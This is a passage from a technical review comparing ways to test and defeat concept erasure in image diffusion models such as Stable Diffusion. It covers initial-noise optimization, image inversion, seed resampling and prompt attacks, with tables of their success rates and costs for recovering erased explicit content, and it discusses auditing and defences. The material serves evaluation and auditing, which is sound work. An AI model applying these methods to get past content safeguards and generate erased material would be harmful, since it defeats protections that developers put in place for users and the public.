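Some of these entries are weaker evidence than they appear. Lu and colleagues' noise-based probe meets several conditions at once, but it adds noise throughout sampling, so it doesn't test an optimized $x_T$. Starting from random noise rules out the picture's influence only if the objective doesn't use the picture either. Rusanovsky and colleagues' random starts don't meet this condition, because the search still aims at a chosen image. IVO's may not meet it either, because the anchor loss, as Li and colleagues write it, depends on the noise recovered from the photograph wherever the search begins. The follow-up appears to avoid this problem, so its random-start result is better evidence.

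*TINA+* uses only the erased model during inversion, but the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated its target pictures. The erased model can probably reconstruct these more easily than photographs from elsewhere, because it is closely related to the model that made them. Li and colleagues replaced the unerased surrogate with erased models but still started from a photograph. To rule out both the photograph and the original model as sources of the concept, a tester would have to use a random start and a search that relies on neither.

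Optimizing the initial noise requires a score for how well the image matches the concept, and a parachute classifier used for this contains its own information about parachutes. A second detector and human judges can confirm that the final image shows a parachute, but not whether the erased model or the classifier supplied the shape. To determine that, the tester has to run the same search, with the same amount of computation, on a model that never learned the concept.

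Li and colleagues came closest to this control when they tried and failed to revive explicit content in F-Lite, whose training data contained none. Their failure is evidence for retention, because a search strong enough to supply the concept by itself should have worked on F-Lite too. But F-Lite is a different model from Stable Diffusion, and the attack could have failed for other reasons. *TINA+* includes neither a model trained without the concept nor human judges.

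### Knowledge left in place, or supplied by the search

The design of some erasure methods makes retention nearly certain. AdvUnlearn does not change the U-Net, so when TINA+ inverts a picture with an empty prompt, it uses the original denoising network, and only the vectors for the empty prompt can differ. TINA+'s 88% success rate on parachutes confirms that this network still works. UCE edits only parts of cross-attention, so the rest of the network keeps whatever visual knowledge it had.

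Methods that retrain the U-Net are harder to judge. STEREO had the lowest TINA+ success rate of the eight models on Van Gogh's style and on three of the four objects, which could mean that it removed more of the concept. But it also does more damage to unrelated concepts, and a generally worse network should reconstruct every picture less well. Inverting pictures of unrelated objects through the same STEREO models would help to separate these explanations. If erasing parachutes degraded their reconstruction no more than that of bicycles, the lower success rate would reflect general damage.

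It is most plausible that the search supplied the concept when the target picture is fully specified and the output is a near copy. The untrained network proves that this can happen, and the likelihood results don't rule it out. The evidence for retention is stronger when the output contains more than the search put in. For example, when IVO used a single reference image throughout, its outputs shared only some local features with that image, so the rest must have come from other sources. Those sources include the unerased surrogate, although its guidance could affect the output only through the noise.

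The two readings could be tested on a model trained from scratch on the same data with every parachute image removed. If inversion and noise optimization mostly exploit retained knowledge, they should succeed much less often on that model than on an erased one. If general visual knowledge and a strong search are enough, they should succeed about equally often on both. Training such a model takes far more computation than any of the attacks, but a small diffusion model and a simple concept would be enough for a first test.

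## Success, cost and access compared

The table below compares methods of testing an erased model by their success rates and the compute and access they require. It includes two attacks that change the prompt, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. Compute is measured in network evaluations, and all success rates are for explicit content, the concept the studies cover most fully.

| Test | Access | Outside material | Cost | Reported success |
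|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Black-box | None | 100 per image; 2,000 for 20 seeds | 1% (SalUn) to 55% (FMN) of images |
| Best-of-N search | Black-box | Classifier or similarity model | 100 per image; 4,000 for 40 seeds | 45.8% (AdvUnlearn) and 69.6% (MACE) of prompts, best of 40 |
| Full-sampler gradients | White-box | Classifier, usually differentiable | 400 per update; 20,000 for 50 updates | No result on erased models |
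| IVO | White-box | Reference image, unerased model, detector | About 800 per prompt | 16% (SalUn) to 100% (FMN) of prompts |
| Ring-A-Bell | Black-box | Text encoder, example prompts | 100 per image | 0.2% (ACE) to 53.1% (EAP) of images |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | White-box | Surrogate diffusion model | A few per update, plus 100 per image | 2.8% (ACE) to 76.4% (ESD) of attempts |

Komaei Koma and colleagues reported the results for new seeds and both prompt attacks. Li and colleagues reported the results for best-of-N search and IVO. They also list UnlearnDiffAtk among the attacks that rely on a surrogate.

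The best-of-N figures come from an ablation in the January version of the IVO paper. Li and colleagues wanted to rule out that IVO succeeds only because it gets many tries at each prompt, so they compared it with a "naive" attack, apparently the unchanged prompt with ordinary random noise. If a prompt counts as a success when the detector flags any of 40 images, the naive attack is a best-of-40 search with the detector as its score. The third row below is calculated from the first with the formula $1-(1-p)^{40}$.

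| Attack | AdvUnlearn | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, one image | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Naive, 40 images | 45.8% | 69.6% |
| Upper limit for 40 ordinary images | 73% | 90% |
| IVO, 40 images | 92.6% | 93.4% |

Every published rate here is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 prompts and a margin of error of about 4 points at most. The naive attack scored well below the upper limit, as expected if a minority of prompts cause most of the failures. IVO did much better with the same number of images, so extra tries don't explain its advantage. But IVO started from noise made by inverting photographs, and the ablation doesn't separate the effect of that starting point from the effect of the optimization.

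### Counting network evaluations

The compute estimates are based on 50 denoising steps with guidance, or 100 evaluations per image. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, and the decoder and detector are excluded. One checkpointed gradient through the full sampler therefore takes 400 evaluations, as calculated earlier.

An IVO update takes very few model evaluations, 5 in the January version and about 8 in the May version. The January version needs one prediction from the erased model, two from the surrogate, and a backward pass through the erased model. The May version needs more because it compares two pairs of predictions.

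Checking whether the concept has returned takes far more model evaluations than updating the noise. Neither version of the paper specifies how often IVO generates an image for this check, but the follow-up study generates one after every update. If the original attack does too, an average search of 5.67 updates takes about 45 evaluations for the updates and 670 for the images. Inverting the photograph adds 50 to 100, for a total of roughly 800. Checking only the final image would reduce the total to about 200, but the tester would have to know in advance when to stop.

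For the follow-up's protocol of five photographs and 30 images per prompt, the total is between 3,400 and 3,700. That is at most a quarter more than generating 30 images from random seeds, so the two would be easy to compare at equal compute. Li and colleagues used 100 denoising steps per image in the January version, which would roughly double the compute needed for IVO's images.

IVO needs even less computation when the attacker reuses noises that have already worked, since trying them on other prompts requires no more gradients. In tests against SLD, which steers sampling away from unsafe content, a pool of about 10 stored noises succeeded in 75% to 80% of attempts, depending on SLD's strength, and a pool of about 100 succeeded in 85% to 90%. These rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a test of only 40 prompts. If so, the larger pool succeeded on just three or four more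 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these searches takes long. Komaei Koma and colleagues needed 44 seconds to generate and score 20 images on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If those images took 100 evaluations each, an IVO search would take about 18 seconds and 50 full-sampler gradient updates about seven and a half minutes. Drawing random noise until ESD produced a parachute would take about nine minutes on average. These estimates are rough, because 40 images took 172 seconds in the same tests, nearly four times as long as 20.

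Memory is a bigger obstacle for some testers. Li and colleagues report that IVO uses about 15 gigabytes when it attacks the first generation of Stable Diffusion at 32-bit precision, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card. FLUX may need several such cards, because one may not have enough memory even to generate an ordinary image. Wallace and colleagues estimate that computing a gradient through the full sampler with checkpointing takes about 20 gigabytes for a large model.

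### The same erased models under seeds and IVO

Five erasure methods appear in both the seed study and the May version of the IVO paper. The January version tested four of them on two sets of prompts, which helps to show how much the prompts matter:

| Method | Re-emergence with new seeds | IVO, May version | IVO, January, NSFW-High | IVO, January, Nude-118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
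| UCE | 25% | 94% | 100% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 22% | 82% | 92% | 37.0% |
| ESD | 7% | 92% | 98% | 59.7% |
| SalUn | 1% | 16% | – | – |

ESD has the widest gap between trying new seeds and using IVO. New seeds would produce the concept in 7% of images for prompts that had passed, while IVO recovered it for 92% of prompts. This is probably partly because ESD left the model able to generate the concept but made the initial noises that produce it uncommon. However, the two percentages exaggerate the difference.

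The first reason is that the 7% is a share of images, from prompts that had already passed once, while the 92% is a share of prompts, each with several tries. By the earlier estimate, about a third of ESD's passing prompts would fail at least once in 20 further draws. Adding the 14% of prompts that failed with the fixed seed gives about 43% of all prompts. That puts random seeds 49 points below IVO instead of 85, and not very far from IVO's 59.7% on Nude-118.

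The prompts also differ. Komaei Koma and colleagues drew theirs at random from a benchmark subset, and the re-emergence rate excludes every prompt that failed the first test. For NSFW-High, Li and colleagues kept only prompts that made an unedited model produce explicit content ten times out of ten. Nude-118 has a looser rule, and IVO's success against ESD was 38 points lower there than on NSFW-High. Its lead over the best prompt attack on ESD also shrank, from 22 points to 4. The best prompt attack on NSFW-High was SneakyPrompt, which swaps suspicious words for substitutes that still convey the meaning to the model. It succeeded on 76.0% of those prompts but only 17.7% of Nude-118, where Ring-A-Bell was best at 55.5%.

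The studies also use different detectors. The seed study relied on Open-NSFW2, while Li and colleagues require at least two of three other detectors to agree. The choice of detector alone can more than double a failure rate, as ESD's results with NudeNet and Open-NSFW2 showed.

Even without an attack, two studies report very different rates for erased objects. With ordinary prompts, Komaei Koma and colleagues found the erased object in 1.2% of images from ESD, 2.6% from UCE and 0.1% from RECELER, while *M-ErasureBench* reports 26.5%, 18.5% and 15.0%. The first study erased ten Imagenette classes, such as parachutes and tench, and used ResNet-50 to recognize them. *M-ErasureBench* erased the ten broader categories of CIFAR-10, another small image collection, and used GroundingDINO, which searches a picture for any object named in text. Nobody has separated the effect of the concepts from that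 of the detector, but the gap between the studies is larger than many differences between erasure methods within either one.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that ESD failed on 12.75% of images with ordinary prompts and new seeds, on 45.68% with Ring-A-Bell's prompts, and on 76.35% of attempts with UnlearnDiffAtk. Changing the prompt therefore defeated ESD more often than redrawing the noise did.

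Despite all this, the methods rank similarly in the two studies, except for MACE and ESD. New seeds revived the concept three times as often in MACE as in ESD, but IVO was more successful against ESD. Its success rate on the 118 prompts of Nude-118 was 23 points higher against ESD than against MACE, a difference too large to be chance. A seed test and a noise optimization can therefore lead to different conclusions about which of two models is safer.

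SalUn did best under both, but it also had the worst image-quality scores in the seed study. Its CLIP similarity between images and harmless versions of the prompts was 0.200, compared with 0.247 for the unerased model and 0.221 for ESD, the next lowest. A model that follows prompts poorly will also tend to fail when an attacker asks for the erased concept, so SalUn's resistance may come partly from general damage to the model. That resistance didn't extend to garbage trucks, which UnlearnDiffAtk and IVO both often recovered.

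### Supplying noise with and without the weights

*M-ErasureBench* distinguishes white-box from black-box access, and in both settings the tester can supply the initial noise. It inverts a picture of the erased concept and starts the erased model from the recovered noise. With white-box access, the erased model performs the inversion. With black-box access, a standard model with the same architecture performs it, so the tester doesn't need the erased weights. Both settings use prompts ranging from an empty string, through the words "image" and "object", to the name of the concept.

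White-box inversion with an empty prompt reproduced the concept more than 90% of the time for methods without adversarial training, which among the three tested are ESD and UCE but not RECELER. *M-ErasureBench* calls white-box inversion the most challenging scenario for a defence, which implies that black-box inversion brought concepts back less often. This is plausible, because noise fitted to one network's denoising path may produce a different image in another network. When the prompt is empty, the mismatch should be small for an edit like UCE's, which mostly changes how the network processes certain words.

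The 90% figure is a poor measure of what ordinary users could do, because the attacker begins with a finished picture of the concept. The untrained-network control showed that noise from inversion can carry much of that picture by itself. The attack also needs more access than the term "black-box" suggests, since the attacker must have a public model with the same architecture and a system that accepts a noise array.

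### Who could use each attack

Almost anyone can change the seed. Hosted image services sometimes let users set it, and even without that setting a user who asks for another picture normally gets new noise, so an erased concept can reappear without any bad intent. With a re-emergence rate of 1%, a million requests like those in the seed study would produce about 10,000 images of the erased concept. Komaei Koma and colleagues call changing the seed a practical threat model, and it is the most realistic of the ones considered here.

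A hosted service has other protections, though. All the automatic success rates count images that a detector flagged, so a service that ran the same detector on its outputs would block every counted success. Images that the detector missed would still get through. These are not rare, since people found about twice as many failures in ESD's images as Open-NSFW2 did.

Few hosted services accept an arbitrary noise array, so IVO, inverted noise and small local moves can't be used directly on most of them. Many do accept an uploaded image, however, and IVO can convert its optimized noise into one, though it then succeeds less often.

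An operator who controls the sampler can also intervene while it runs. *M-ErasureBench* proposes a defence called IRECE, which finds the part of a half-finished image that corresponds to the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. IRECE locates that part with the unerased model's cross-attention, so the operator has to keep that model available. Under white-box inversion, IRECE reduced reproduction of the concept by up to 40%. When the weights are open, the defence is close to useless against a determined user, who can leave it out.

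People who hold the weights can run every attack in the table, but they also have easier options. They can download the original model if it is public, or otherwise fine-tune the erased model on pictures of the concept. *M-ErasureBench* cites earlier work in which a few samples were enough. If fine-tuning took 1,000 single-example updates, as many as ESD uses for erasure, it would require about 3,000 network evaluations, the same as generating 30 images. The model would then produce the concept from ordinary prompts and seeds, without any search.

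### Threat or audit

An obvious objection to gradient attacks on noise is that, given these easier options, a high success rate for IVO has little bearing on how much harm an erased model can do.

Li and colleagues describe the surrogate as a standard public model, not the private weights from which a developer produced the erased version. An attacker might therefore recover a concept from a model whose original was never released. But their main experiments don't test that case, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was both the surrogate and the original for every erased model. The erased surrogates they used also came from it. A fair test would pair an erased model with a separately trained surrogate, and even then the attacker could choose fine-tuning instead.

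The objection is therefore mostly right about misuse, but it is much weaker against using these attacks in audits, which is mainly what Li and colleagues intend IVO for. A developer who has just erased the concept of parachutes from a model already has the weights, the unerased model and as many parachute pictures as the test requires. The developer therefore already meets the access requirements that make IVO impractical for an outsider, and the attack takes little computation compared with the erasure itself.

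An audit should still match the developer's claim. If the claim is that users of a hosted service will rarely see a parachute, sampling random seeds tests it directly, whereas neither IVO nor a full-sampler gradient can estimate that probability. Five hundred seeds for one prompt would take 50,000 network evaluations, or about 18 minutes at the A100 speed above. If the claim is that the released weights can no longer produce parachutes, finding none in 500 seeds is too weak a test, and an optimized search is worth running. The ESD team made this second kind of claim about users with access to the weights. IVO's results and the success of fine-tuning both count against it, whether or not a real attacker would use IVO.

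Auditors also need to report how the erasure affected the model's other outputs. SalUn would come first among the five shared methods if they were ranked only by resistance to seeds and IVO, and a developer could beat its score by damaging the model further.
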